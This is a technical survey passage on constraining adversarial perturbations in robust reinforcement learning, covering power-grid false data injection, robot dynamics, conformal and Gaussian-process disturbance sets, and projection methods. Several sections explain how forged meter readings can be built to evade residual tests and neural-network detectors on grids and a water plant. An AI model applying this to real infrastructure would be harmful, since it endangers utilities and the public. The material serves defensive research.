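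The changes that leave the residual unchanged form an n-dimensional subspace of an m-dimensional space. For the three meters, this is a plane in three-dimensional space. For a standard test grid with 300 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet), it has roughly 300 dimensions out of 1,122. A perturbation drawn at random from a norm ball has practically no chance of landing in this subspace. The threshold also allows perturbations close to the subspace. With τ = 0.1, the three ammeter readings may disagree by up to about 0.17 amperes, and Liu and colleagues also study attacks that exploit this tolerance.

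An attacker with access to only some meters needs a change of the form Hc that is zero at all the other meters. At the junction, the attacker needs two meters, and any two will do. Liu and colleagues prove that access to more than m − n meters is always enough. On the 300-bus grid, that means more than 800 meters, but far fewer are usually enough because each unknown affects only a few readings. In most of their simulations on that grid, ten meters were enough to give one unknown a false value of the attacker's choice.

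Electrical laws govern the currents, but an attacker can easily forge readings that violate them. The readings 11, 6 and 4 are outside the feasible set only because the control centre would reject them before any policy acted on them. The set therefore depends on the detector as well as the grid, and it changes if the operator changes τ. A broken meter can also produce readings that violate electrical laws, so the subspace would be too small a set for a policy that receives raw readings and has to cope with ordinary faults.

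### A search that respects linear constraints

Methods that fool image classifiers usually ignore physical constraints. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) write in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* that attacks on grids differ from attacks on images because of physical laws, the structure of the system and the detectors already in place. According to the comparison in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), a standard gradient attack that works well against image classifiers can fail against grid detectors because its changes must also satisfy the physical constraints.

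Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *ConAML*, built a search that satisfies linear constraints at every step. Its target is a neural network that classifies sensor readings as normal or false, and the attacker controls a subset of the sensors. Let M be the readings of these sensors, and let them obey ΦM = b for a known matrix Φ and vector b. The true readings already satisfy the equation, so the forged ones satisfy it exactly when Φδ = 0. The search then works as follows:

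1. Compute how the network's error changes with each reading (the gradient), and set the entries for sensors out of reach to zero.
2. Divide the attacker's sensors into independent ones and dependent ones, whose changes follow from the constraints. At the junction, meters 2 and 3 could be independent and meter 1 dependent.
3. Keep the gradient for the independent sensors and calculate the matching changes for the dependent ones.
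4. Scale the result so that the largest change equals a fixed step size, and add it to the readings.
5. Stop if the network now classifies the readings as normal. Otherwise go back to step 1, up to a maximum number of rounds.

The readings stay on the permitted plane because the sum of two permitted changes is also permitted. But step 3 ignores how the dependent sensors affect the network's error, so the search can move in the wrong direction, and Li and colleagues accurately call their method "best-effort search". They illustrate their constraints with an error of 2x² + 2y² and the condition 2x + y = 2, starting at x = 0.4 and y = 1.2, where the error is 3.2. The attacker wants to increase the error. If x is the independent variable, its gradient is positive, so the search might raise x to 0.5. The constraint then lowers y to 1.0, and the error falls to 2.5. If y is independent, the search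 might raise it to 1.4, which lowers x to 0.3 and increases the error to 4.1. Projecting the whole gradient onto the line would avoid the problem.

To handle inequalities, the search first takes an unconstrained step. If that step violates any of them, the search returns to the last valid point, treats the violated inequalities as equalities and steps along them instead. After the next valid step, it drops these equalities and tries an unconstrained step again.

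The attacker also doesn't know the readings of the other sensors, which affect the network's output. Li and colleagues therefore draw plausible values from historical data and look for a single change that fools the network for most of them. In the hardest setting, which they call black-box, the attacker has no access to the operator's network either and develops the attack on a substitute network.

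The method was tested on two simulated attacks. The first used a 39-bus power grid with 46 current readings. The attacker began with false data that passed the residual test, then added changes of the form Hc to get past a neural network with 98.3% accuracy. The second used records from SWaT, a small but working water treatment plant built for research. Readings from seven of its flow meters must satisfy inequalities set by how the pipes are connected. For example, one flow can never exceed another upstream of it, and two meters on the same line may differ by at most 0.0403. The neural network in this test had 97.2% accuracy.

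The last two columns of the table compare two attackers who know the network completely, one with constraints and one without. Size is the Euclidean norm of the total false data.

| System | Sensors attacked | False readings caught, black-box | Size with constraints | Size without constraints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid | 10 | 14.4% | 2,528 | 4,077 |
| Grid | 13 | 4.3% | 4,984 | 8,404 |
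| Grid | 15 | 28.1% | 7,029 | 7,979 |
| Water plant | 2 | 1.3% | 0.74 | 3.24 |
| Water plant | 5 | 2.3% | 0.75 | 2.85 |
| Water plant | 7 | 1.1% | 1.05 | 4.31 |

The constraints shrank the attacks on the water plant to about a quarter of their size, but hardly helped the detector. All black-box searches took less than half a second, which is shorter than the two to four seconds that typically pass between readings in grid control systems. Li and colleagues also tried an earlier method that learns the constraints from data. On the grid, this method fooled the neural network every time, but more than 90% of the readings it produced violated the physical constraints, so the residual test would have removed them.

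When the attacker knew all the readings but not the network, the detector at the water plant caught none of the forgeries if the attacker controlled two meters, 53% with five and 89% with seven. This is odd because an attacker with seven meters can leave five of them alone, so the feasible set for seven contains the set for two. Li and colleagues attribute the higher detection rates to the more complex constraints, which can make the search harder but can't make the best attack weaker. The test records for seven meters also started with noise in all seven, which gave the attacker more to hide.

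Li and colleagues attacked only fixed detectors and left adversarial retraining to future work. Their results show that an adversary can search a constrained set quickly, but not what a policy would learn from training against that adversary.

### Nonlinear laws

In the linear model, physical laws restrict the perturbation to the subspace of changes Hc, which is the same at every operating point as long as the grid's layout stays the same. The set depends on the state under the full equations for alternating current, z = h(x) + e, because h is nonlinear.

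The power of a 1-ohm heater, in watts, is the square of its voltage. If the true voltage is 10 V, an attacker who wants to report 11 V has to raise the power reading by 21 W, from 100 to 121. At 20 V, the same 1 V increase requires adding 41 W. In general, the perturbations that match the physics depend on the true state x. They have the form h(x + c) − h(x), where h maps the state to the readings and c is the attacker's change to the state. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) describes the valid readings as a curved surface and the residual as the squared distance to it.

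A search that moves in straight lines moves off such a surface. At 10 V, a linear estimate changes the heater's power by 20 W per volt, which is wrong by 1 W for a 1 V change and by 25 W for a 5 V change. Li and colleagues suggest changing some readings freely and computing the others from them, as one can compute the heater's power from its voltage. They acknowledge that this may not work for many practical systems, because it needs an explicit formula for each dependent reading.

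A general-purpose optimizer can handle the equations directly. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, looked for operating points of a 14-bus grid at which a neural network badly mispredicts the voltage. The search changed generator settings as little as possible while requiring the network to predict at least 94% of the nominal voltage at a chosen bus and the full power-flow equations to give at most 90%. It succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts, and in one case a change of 4% of nominal voltage at a single bus was enough. The 26 failures do not prove that no such point exists, because the optimizer only searches locally.

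Parker's successful searches took 14 seconds on average. At that rate, a training run with one search at each of a million time steps would take more than five months. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026) likewise solves constrained problems to produce false data that fit the alternating-current equations and stay below the detector's thresholds. It uses these data to benchmark a state estimator, which requires far fewer examples than training a policy would.

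### Bodies, contact and friction

In robotics, the adversary may change the robot itself, for example its mass. Many simulators will run even with physically impossible values. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) notes that most methods for varying a simulator cannot guarantee physical plausibility, and gives bodies with negative mass as an example. If only the mass varies, the adversary can choose its logarithm, which ensures that the mass is positive.

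A body has three moments of inertia, which measure how strongly it resists rotation about its three main axes, and none of them can exceed the sum of the other two. Moments of 1, 1 and 1.5 are possible, but if only the last rises by 50%, to 2.25, no physical body can have all three, even though each looks reasonable on its own.

In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion*, Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026) vary the mass, centre of mass and inertia of a robot's parts while keeping its body physically possible. Ten numbers describe each rigid part: one for its mass, three for its centre of mass and six for its inertia. They fit into a 4 × 4 matrix J, and the part is physically consistent if J is *positive definite*, meaning that vᵀJv > 0 for every nonzero vector v. Any such matrix can be written as J = LLᵀ with L triangular, and any triangular L with positive diagonal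 entries gives a consistent J. Xue and colleagues therefore perturb L instead of J. They also show that ten unrestricted numbers can describe every consistent change.

Training used random variation and no adversary, and the resulting policy controlled seven real humanoid robots it had never seen. An adversary could choose the same ten numbers, but it would still need limits on their size, because physical consistency alone would allow a 500 kg forearm.

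Friction produces a feasible set that depends on both state and action. A car's tyres can supply only a limited total force, which braking and turning share. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, they can accelerate the car at up to about 7.8 m/s² in any direction. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², it has about 5 m/s² left for turning. On snow, with a coefficient of 0.3, the total is about 2.9 m/s², so the car can't brake at 6 m/s².

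The formula is simple, but its coefficient is hard to determine. *Sim-to-Real* (2018), which trained a four-legged robot in simulation, reports that contact parameters are difficult to identify accurately. Its estimate of the robot's inertia was also uncertain because it assumed uniform density, so the paper varied the inertia between 50% and 150% of that estimate. It kept all such ranges narrow enough to avoid overly cautious gaits.

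The ground can push on a robot's foot only while the two touch, so the range of possible ground disturbances jumps from empty just before the foot lands to wide just after. This jump violates the continuity that Goktas and Greenwald require for a best action to exist.

### What an attacker controls

With a deliberate attacker, the designer also has to guess what the attacker knows and can access. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows H, but they note that maintenance and faults often change a grid's layout, and that normally only the control centre has the current version. Li and colleagues expect an attacker to recover many linear constraints by watching the compromised sensors for long enough. Biehler, Zhong and Shi (2021), in *SAGE*, assume an insider who knows the whole system and can inject data anywhere. They say the main limitation of their attack is that the insider must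 know the physical constraints and the monitoring method in advance.

A designer who doesn't know which meters an attacker controls can let the adversary change all of them, which is safe but pessimistic. Allowing any ten of the 1,122 meters on the 300-bus grid is closer to a real attack, but there are about 8 × 10²³ ways to choose them. An adversary that can pick a new ten at every time step is also stronger than an intruder who has broken into ten particular meters and has to keep using them. To model that intruder, the designer has to include the list of compromised meters in the state.

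## Estimating the set from data or from the policy's sensitivity

Many disturbances have no usable formula. A designer may know the mass and thrust of a small quadrotor but not how the air pushes on it near the floor, and no physical law gives the error of a lane detector in snow. The designer can measure past disturbances and fit a set around them, or ignore where the disturbance comes from and estimate the set from how much error the policy tolerates.

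### Bounds from a Gaussian process

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) estimated a disturbance bound for a quadrotor while it flew. They began with a rough model that predicts vertical acceleration from thrust and gravity. Subtracting the prediction from the measured acceleration gives one sample of the disturbance d at the current state x (altitude and vertical speed).

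A *Gaussian process* extends these samples to states the quadrotor has not visited. It assumes that the disturbance is similar in nearby states, and a function called the kernel sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. For every state it gives a mean d̄(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), from which the bound follows:

$$\hat{D}(x)=\big[\bar d(x)-z\,\sigma(x),\ \ \bar d(x)+z\,\sigma(x)\big]$$

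For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. A disturbance with two components needs a box of two intervals, each with z ≈ 2.24, so that the whole box contains the disturbance with 95% probability. σ(x) is small in states near the data and grows farther away, so the set widens with distance from the data.

If the assumptions behind the Gaussian process hold, the true disturbance at any single state lies within the bound with 95% probability. The probability that the bound is right at every state at once is lower. Fisac and colleagues prove that it is enough for safety if the bound is right just along the edge of one safe region around the current state. That joint probability is still hard to compute, because the numerical methods they cite can handle only about 25 points at a time. They therefore checked only the current state in flight.

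The check mattered when the quadrotor replaced its initial bound, ±1.5 m/s² in every state, with one estimated from 10 seconds of data. The new bound was too narrow, and the measured disturbances kept approaching its edge. As confidence in the bound fell, a backup controller repeatedly took over and kept the quadrotor away from the ground. A third bound, estimated from 20 seconds of data, gave a safe region whose size was between those of the first two, and the backup controller no longer had to step in for this reason.

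Fisac and colleagues treat d as a fixed function of the state, so the bound tightens as measurements accumulate. A gust that differs on every visit to a state counts as measurement noise, and the designer would have to add its range separately. They also assume that the disturbance does not depend on the command, so the set is Δ(s) rather than Δ(s,a), though they note that the theory carries over to the general case. A designer could add the command to the inputs of the Gaussian process, but would then need data for many combinations of state and command. This can be worth the effort for systems like the slipping car from earlier, whose largest slip depended on how hard it steered.

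### Sets learned from pairs of images

A box with one interval per pixel would be a poor description of what snow does to a camera image. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learned such sets from pairs of images, each consisting of a clean image x and a perturbed version of it. They used a *conditional variational autoencoder*, which has three parts:

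- An encoder receives both images and compresses what distinguishes them into a short list of numbers z, the code.
- A decoder g receives x and z and reconstructs the perturbed image.
- A prior network receives only x and predicts which codes are likely.

Training improves the reconstruction while keeping the encoder's codes close to the prior's predictions. Afterwards the encoder is no longer needed, and the perturbation set is

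$$S(x)=\{\,g(z,x):\ \lVert z\rVert\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

with z measured relative to the prior's mean and spread. This is still a norm ball, but a ball of codes, which the decoder turns into a set of images that depends on x. An adversary can search it with the usual gradient methods.

Wong and Kolter prove that sufficiently good training gives the set a *necessary subset* property: the set contains a close approximation of the real perturbed image. A set containing every image would satisfy this property perfectly, so the property doesn't rule out images that could never occur. A second property, *sufficient likelihood*, requires random draws from the set to produce the real perturbed image with reasonable probability. This counts against sets made up mostly of irrelevant images, but it doesn't exclude any particular irrelevant image.

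They tested the method on small photographs with twelve kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur. With ε = 10.2, a classifier trained against an adversary in the learned set classified 55.6% of images correctly under the worst perturbation in that set. Training directly on the corrupted images gave 17.8%, and the better of two classifiers trained on norm balls reached 23.6%. This comparison favours the new method, because the test adversary searched the same set that the method had used in training. On three corruptions absent from training, which make a fairer test, the classifier scored 89.9%, against 85.0% for direct training. A quarter of the real corruptions had codes outside even the largest ball.

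A second experiment used photographs of scenes under 25 lighting conditions. Worst-case accuracy rose from 27.1% to 35.4%, but accuracy under the recorded lighting fell from 45.2% to 41.7%.

These were image-recognition tasks without a policy. For a driving policy, the designer would need pairs showing the same scene with and without snow, and the decoder would also need the action as an input if the action affects the error.

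### Conformal sets

*Conformal prediction* offers a guarantee that does not depend on a Gaussian process or a well-trained decoder. It needs a predictor of any quality and n past cases that played no part in fitting it:

1. For each past case, compute a score that measures how far the real outcome was from the prediction.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n+1)(1−α), rounded up, where α is the accepted rate of misses. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest.
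3. For a new case, the set contains every outcome whose score is no larger than that.

The new case's score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The only assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that swapping the new case with any past one would not change the probabilities. The set is still valid if the predictor is bad, but it will be large.

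The score determines the shape of the set. Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, use

$$\text{score}(x,y)=\max_{k}\ \big\{w_k^{\top}(y-\hat f(x))+b_k\big\}$$

where y is the outcome and f̂(x) the prediction. The resulting set is a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, and linear inequalities describe it. They choose the faces so that a decision made with the set has the lowest possible worst-case loss, and then recompute the cut-off on fresh data. The fresh data are necessary because faces tuned to the old cases fit them too closely, and the set then misses more new outcomes than it should. In their experiments, which concerned single decisions and not reinforcement learning, coverage stayed close to the 90% target. The smallest sets did not consistently give the lowest worst-case cost.

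Such a set is less suitable for an adversary. The score depends only on the prediction error, so the set has the same size and shape around every prediction and does not grow when it snows. Dividing the score by an estimate of the typical error in each state would help the set adapt. A more basic problem is that the method is allowed to leave out up to 10% of outcomes, and it lowers the worst-case loss by leaving out harmful ones, which adversarial training is supposed to include.

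*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) calibrates a set that varies with both state and action. Its *world model* is a network that compresses camera images into a short description z and predicts, for an action a, a probability distribution over the next description. The set F(z,a) contains the distributions within a certain distance of this prediction, and conformal prediction determines that distance. A separate test removes descriptions unlike anything in the training data, because an adversary would otherwise exploit ones that match no physical scene.

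Seo and Bajcsy used adversaries confined to the feasible set F(z,a) to train safety filters, which override a robot's dangerous commands. One of their test systems is a simulated car whose steering command randomly changes sign. If the policy commands a turn of a radians per second, the car may turn at −a instead, so the perturbation is either 0 or −2a. When the policy drives straight, a is 0 and the adversary can't change the steering. On a real robot arm, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%.

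### What coverage does not promise

A coverage of 90% is an average over all cases. If nine drives in ten are on dry roads and the rest are on snow, a set that always contains the outcome on dry roads and never does on snow has 90% coverage. The guarantee also applies to only one new case at a time. In a run of 1,000 steps with a separate set for each step, about 100 outcomes would fall outside their sets, unless the score measures the largest error over the whole run.

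An attacker breaks the exchangeability assumption. Past cases show how often each size of error occurred in ordinary operation, but an attacker can choose an error outside the set every time. Calibrating on recorded attacks helps only if the next attacker behaves like the earlier ones.

States missing from the data pose a similar problem, because there are no past scores from which to estimate the errors there. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies a known theorem that bounds the loss of coverage by the shift in the distribution of states where the policy fails. A robot that starts farther from the obstacles may lose little coverage, because it still fails in much the same places. There is no such assurance for a car that first encounters a tunnel after calibration.

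### Sizing the set by the harm it does

In the hopper experiments of Chen, Liu and Katz, errors of the same size did very different amounts of harm depending on which coordinate they affected. The most vulnerable coordinate also changed with the size of the error. It was the torso's height for errors up to 0.3, and the torso's angular velocity at 0.4.

They therefore ask how large a set of false readings can be before it costs a given policy more than a chosen amount of return. Their answer is the Performance-Degradation Non-Uniform Uncertainty Set, or PD-NUUS. It is a box around the true state s in which each coordinate i has its own budget r_i(s):

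$$B_r(s)=\{\hat s:\ |\hat s_i-s_i|\le r_i(s)\ \text{for every } i\}$$

The designer picks a tolerance β, the most discounted return that the policy may lose. The ideal budgets are as large as possible on average without letting any adversary inside the boxes cause a loss above β. The designer calculates this loss from the *advantage* A(s,a), which measures how much better action a is than the policy's average action in s. The loss is the discounted average of −A(s,a) over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes while acting on false readings, divided by 1 − γ. These states are hard to identify because a deceived hopper enters states that it would otherwise never reach, and finding them would require running it against each adversary.

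Chen, Liu and Katz replace the condition with a computable *surrogate constraint*. It averages over the states that the policy visits without interference, and adds a penalty of α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the false reading changes the policy's action probabilities. A perturbation that changes the policy's behavior a lot therefore counts for more than its immediate effect. They prove that the true loss exceeds β by at most γ²G²/(2α(1−γ)³), where G is the largest advantage in absolute value. This guarantee is very weak. With G = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.15, the value they used for one hopper policy, the permitted excess is about 3.3 million, while that policy's total discounted return is about 269.

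For a small perturbation δ, the penalized loss in state s is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H(s)\,\delta-g(s)^{\top}\delta$$

where g(s) contains the slopes and H(s) the curvature. To make the problem solvable by formula, they replace H with a larger diagonal matrix M, so that the coordinates no longer interact. The solution is

$$r_i(s)=\frac{\kappa-|g_i(s)|}{M_{ii}(s)},\qquad \kappa^2=\frac{2(1-\gamma)\beta+\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_i g_i^2/M_{ii}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_i 1/M_{ii}\big]}$$

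The number κ is the same in every state and comes from runs of the undisturbed policy. In an example with a single state, two coordinates, zero slopes and curvatures of 1 and 100, setting γ = 0.99 and β = 20 gives κ = 0.63. The budgets are then 0.63 for the first coordinate and 0.0063 for the second. The formula is valid only if every budget lies between zero and a fixed maximum.

During a test, the program computes the budgets at each state, an attacker picks a false reading inside the box, and the policy acts on it. Chen, Liu and Katz ran this test on three simulated robots, with four training algorithms and four attackers. The table gives the largest loss of discounted return that any attacker caused on HalfCheetah, a running robot. PPO is an ordinary training method, and the other three algorithms are designed to resist false readings.

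| Training method | Return without attack | Loss, norm ball with ε = 0.1 | Loss, PD-NUUS with β = 20 | Loss, PD-NUUS with β = 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 421.5 | 253.5 | 17.2 | 34.2 |
| SA-PPO | 349.4 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 22.4 |
| ATLA-PPO | 345.7 | 102.0 | 13.4 | 26.1 |
| WocaR-PPO | 331.4 | 8.8 | 19.9 | 44.4 |

The same ball severely degrades one policy and is harmless to another, whereas the tolerance β predicts the loss fairly well. Over all 48 combinations of robot, algorithm and tolerance, the largest loss stayed within β in 77% of cases and within 1.25β in 85%. Some of the exceptions were large, such as the ATLA-PPO hopper's loss of 127.7 at β = 40.

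The results depend heavily on the penalty α, which was tuned separately for each robot and algorithm. Removing the penalty raised the PPO hopper's loss at β = 20 from 2.7 to 228.7. For the ATLA-PPO hopper, raising α from 0.0075 to 0.02 would have reduced the loss from 127.7 to 17.7. The formula also becomes unreliable when many budgets reach their maximum, as 36% did for the PPO hopper at β = 40 without the penalty.

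A policy can also fail late in the run with only a small loss in discounted return. With β = 40, one attacker reduced the SA-PPO hopper's discounted return by only 12%, from 256.4 to 226.7, but its total reward fell by 63%, from 3,203 to 1,198. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps into the run has less than 1% of its original weight.

PD-NUUS gives large budgets to coordinates the policy barely uses and small budgets to those it is very sensitive to, regardless of sensor accuracy. It does not estimate which perturbations are realizable. The boxes also do not account for links between coordinates, so they can contain contradictory readings. A real sensor error may well lie outside the box, in which case the limit on lost return does not apply.

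Chen, Liu and Katz used the method only to evaluate finished policies and write that its effect on training is unknown. They expect the budgets to be unreliable early in training, when the sampled runs come from a policy that is still poor. The method would also conflict with the aim of training, because it would give the smallest budgets to the coordinates where the policy is most fragile and most needs practice.

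Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, use the noisy-action model of Tessler and colleagues but adjust the adversary's share of the executed action during training, based on how far its action is from the policy's. (Their formula increases the share when the two actions move closer together, although their text describes the opposite.) They avoided a fixed share because 20% lowered nominal performance on some robots, while 1% did little for robustness. The adjustment isn't based on measurements of a real actuator, so it also doesn't show which perturbations can occur.

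### When training moves the policy away from its data

Any set estimated from data reflects the policy that was running when the designer collected the data. Training against the set changes the policy, and the new policy visits other states, where the estimate may be wrong. New data would give a new set, and training against that set would change the policy again. PD-NUUS has the same problem because its slopes, curvatures and κ are specific to one policy.

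The problem is worse if the surroundings react. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps clear of a tube of radius r around it. Conformal prediction sets r from past runs. With a smaller r the car can drive more aggressively, but pedestrians respond by walking differently, so the r computed from past runs may no longer cover their behavior. The paper calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

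They solve it by changing the policy in limited steps. The car starts with a radius known to be safe, such as 2 metres. After running policy π_j many times, they compute the radius q_j that covers the observed behavior, and then allow for the next change of policy:

$$r_{j+1}=q_j+L\,\lVert\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert$$

The constant L limits how far the pedestrian's path can move per unit of change in the car's commands. If q_j is 1.2 metres, L is 3 metres per m/s² and no command changes by more than 0.1 m/s², the next radius is 1.5 metres. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar offset, and *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same principle to groups of agents.

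The guarantee then depends on L, which nobody knows exactly for a pedestrian. It also requires a lot of data. For a miss rate of at most 10%, with 95% confidence in the calibration, the formula of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues needs at least 150 runs under each policy, or 150,000 runs for a thousand policy updates.

A designer could instead reweight each old case by the ratio of its likelihood under the new policy to its likelihood under the old one. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that these ratios are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces. Its method turns the ratio into a setting that controls how far the new policy may depart from the old one. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a safety margin at which the cycle stabilizes, so that the policy built with this margin produces the same behavior in others that the margin was calibrated on.

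Adversarial training adds a further shift, because the adversary learns to push the system towards states where the policy does badly. Ordinary operation often rarely reaches these states. A Gaussian process gives the adversary more freedom there, since σ(x) grows away from the data, whereas a conformal set with a fixed cut-off stays the same size even where data is scarce. New measurements would correct both, but taking them would require putting the real machine into those states.

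## Keeping the adversary inside the set during training

Once a designer has defined Δ(s,a), the training loop has to apply it at every time step. The adversary's network can output numbers of any size, so the loop needs a rule that turns each output, the *proposal*, into a permitted perturbation δ. For an adversary that disturbs the action, one round of training looks like this:

```
for each time step:
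    o        ← observe(s)
    a        ← sample from policy(o)
    proposal ← sample from adversary(s, a)
    δ        ← enforce(proposal, Δ(s, a))
    s', r    ← simulator(s, a, δ)
    store s, o, a, proposal, δ, r, s'
    s        ← s'

after each batch of steps:
    update the policy to raise the return, with reward r
    update the adversary to lower it, with reward −r
```

The adversary samples after the policy and sees the state, the observation and the action, as in Schott and colleagues' version. If it disturbs the observation instead, its two lines move above the policy's, and the feasible set can depend only on the state and the past.

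Most research on the `enforce` line comes from *action-constrained reinforcement learning*, which keeps a policy's actions within limits such as a robot's maximum torque. The same methods work for an adversary if the designer treats δ as its action and (s,a) as its state. Experiments in that field train policies without an adversary, so their rankings of the methods may not carry over exactly. In particular, a learned adversary tends to choose δ at the edge of its feasible set, where several of these methods behave worst.

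### One proposal under different rules

Suppose the lane-keeping car's wheels are at 4°, the command is 0°, and δ can lie between −0.5° and 4°. The adversary draws its proposals from a normal distribution with a mean of −3° and a standard deviation of 1°, and the first draw is −3.2°.

| Rule | Perturbation applied | Probability to use in the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clipping or projection | −0.5° | Density of the proposal, −3.2° |
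| Rescaling (radial squashing) | −0.45° | Density of the proposal, corrected for the stretching of the scale |
| Rejection | None yet; the program draws again | Density of the accepted draw, divided by the chance of landing in the set |
| Penalty | −3.2° | Density of the proposal |

The last column matters because policy-gradient methods make a sampled choice more likely if it turned out better than average, and less likely if it turned out worse. They do this using the gradient of the choice's log-probability with respect to the network's parameters. If the program records the wrong probability, the update can go in the wrong direction.

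### Clipping and projection

Clipping replaces −3.2° with the nearest permitted value. If every coordinate of δ has its own fixed limits, the program can clip the coordinates one at a time, but this fails when the limit on one coordinate depends on another. On a dry road, a car's tyres can supply about 7.8 m/s² of braking and turning combined. If the car is coasting straight ahead and the adversary proposes 6 m/s² of each, both numbers are below 7.8, but the total is about 8.5. *Projection* finds the nearest point in the whole set:

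$$\delta=\arg\min_{d\in\Delta(s,a)}\ \lVert d-\tilde\delta\rVert^2$$

where δ̃ is the proposal. Here it gives about 5.5 m/s² of each. With linear constraints, this is a *quadratic program*, a standard optimization problem that the computer has to solve again whenever the set changes. The set should be convex, because otherwise there may be several nearest points.

Projection sends many proposals to the same perturbation. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. In the car example, −1°, −3.2° and −40° all become −0.5° and lead to the same reward, so the outcome does not show the adversary that −1° was closest to the set.

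Aliasing also changes the probabilities. The car's adversary now applies exactly −0.5° in 99.4% of draws, and the normal density at −0.5° does not give that probability. The program should therefore record the density of the proposal. Markgraf and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that this gives an unbiased gradient. It works because the projection can be treated as part of the simulator, which makes the proposal the adversary's action.

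The gradient can still carry very little information, because only 0.6% of the proposals land inside the set and test other perturbations. If the policy learns to cope with −0.5° but becomes weak against 2°, this adversary will take a long time to find this weakness.

Some algorithms update the adversary without using probabilities. They train a *critic*, a network that estimates the return from each state and action, and move the adversary's output in the direction that improves the estimate. If the projection is in the simulator, aliasing makes an accurate critic flat in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, so the critic's gradient can't guide the output back into the set. If the projection is the last layer of the adversary's network, its derivative is zero in that direction, which *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) calls the zero-gradient issue.

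Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable value is the same for both placements. Every update is also the same for a common family of algorithms that sample their actions and whose critic takes only the state as input. The placements differ for deterministic policies. The results were similar on a pendulum, but the simulator placement clearly did better on three harder tasks, and several runs with the projection layer never converged. The simulator placement benefits from the critic's errors, since an imperfect critic usually has some slope outside the set.

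The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to ‖δ̃ − δ‖², the squared distance that the projection moved the proposal. With a penalty, the projection layer matched or beat placing the projection in the simulator, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. Markgraf and colleagues tried two forms of penalty for the layer. A penalty on each sample pulls proposals only as far as the boundary, while a second critic that predicts future penalties can pull them further inside. The per-sample penalty did better on a navigation task whose best actions lay on the boundary. An adversary's best actions are often on the boundary too, so this form may also suit adversarial training. The penalty should apply only to the adversary, because the policy doesn't control the adversary's proposals.

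*Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 algorithms on simulated robots. The table shows average rewards for two of the tasks. HalfCheetah had a limit on total mechanical power, which depends on joint speed, and the two-legged Walker had limits on both power and torque. TD3 chooses its actions deterministically, while SAC samples them.

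| Method | Algorithm | HalfCheetah | Walker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projection, critic trained on executed actions | TD3 | 6,062 | 856 |
| Projection, critic trained on proposals | TD3 | 8,255 | 3,959 |
| The same with a penalty | TD3 | 8,475 | 4,102 |
| Frank–Wolfe | TD3 | 6,213 | 3,408 |
| α-projection | TD3 | 9,165 | 3,377 |
| Radial squashing | TD3 | 8,736 | 3,467 |
| Projection, critic trained on proposals, with a penalty | SAC | 9,973 | 4,127 |
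| α-projection | SAC | 9,646 | 4,105 |
| Radial squashing | SAC | 7,904 | 3,961 |

The first row does badly because the update evaluates the critic on proposals outside the set, and none of these appear in the critic's training data. Storing the proposal avoids this problem without extra computation. The Frank–Wolfe method, from *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, computes a better action inside the set and trains the network to imitate it, which avoids differentiating through the projection. This did well on a simple robot arm but not on the two robots in the table, and it requires solving several optimization problems per update.

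Projection layers were too slow for the full versions of these tasks because they require so many projections. If one projection takes a millisecond, projecting once per step for two million simulator steps takes about half an hour. If each step also triggers an update on 100 stored samples, and the layer projects every one, the total rises to about 56 hours. In smaller runs on HalfCheetah, the layer scored 7,053, compared with 6,787 for projection in the simulator with a penalty.

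### Rescaling

Rescaling shrinks the whole range of possible outputs into the permitted set. For a fixed interval, most software passes the output through the tanh function, which lies between −1 and 1, and multiplies it by the limit. Kasaura and colleagues extend this to other sets with *radial squashing*. Let c be a central point of the set, and let b be the point where the line from c through the proposal crosses the boundary. The perturbation is

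$$\delta=c+\tanh\!\left(\frac{\lVert\tilde\delta-c\rVert}{\lVert b-c\rVert}\right)(b-c)$$

For the car, c is 1.75° and the nearer boundary is −0.5°, so a proposal of −3.2° becomes a perturbation of −0.45°. Different proposals always give different perturbations, so the gradient never vanishes. It does become small near the boundary, where changing the proposal by 1° moves the perturbation by less than 0.1°. The adversary can approach the boundary but never reach it.

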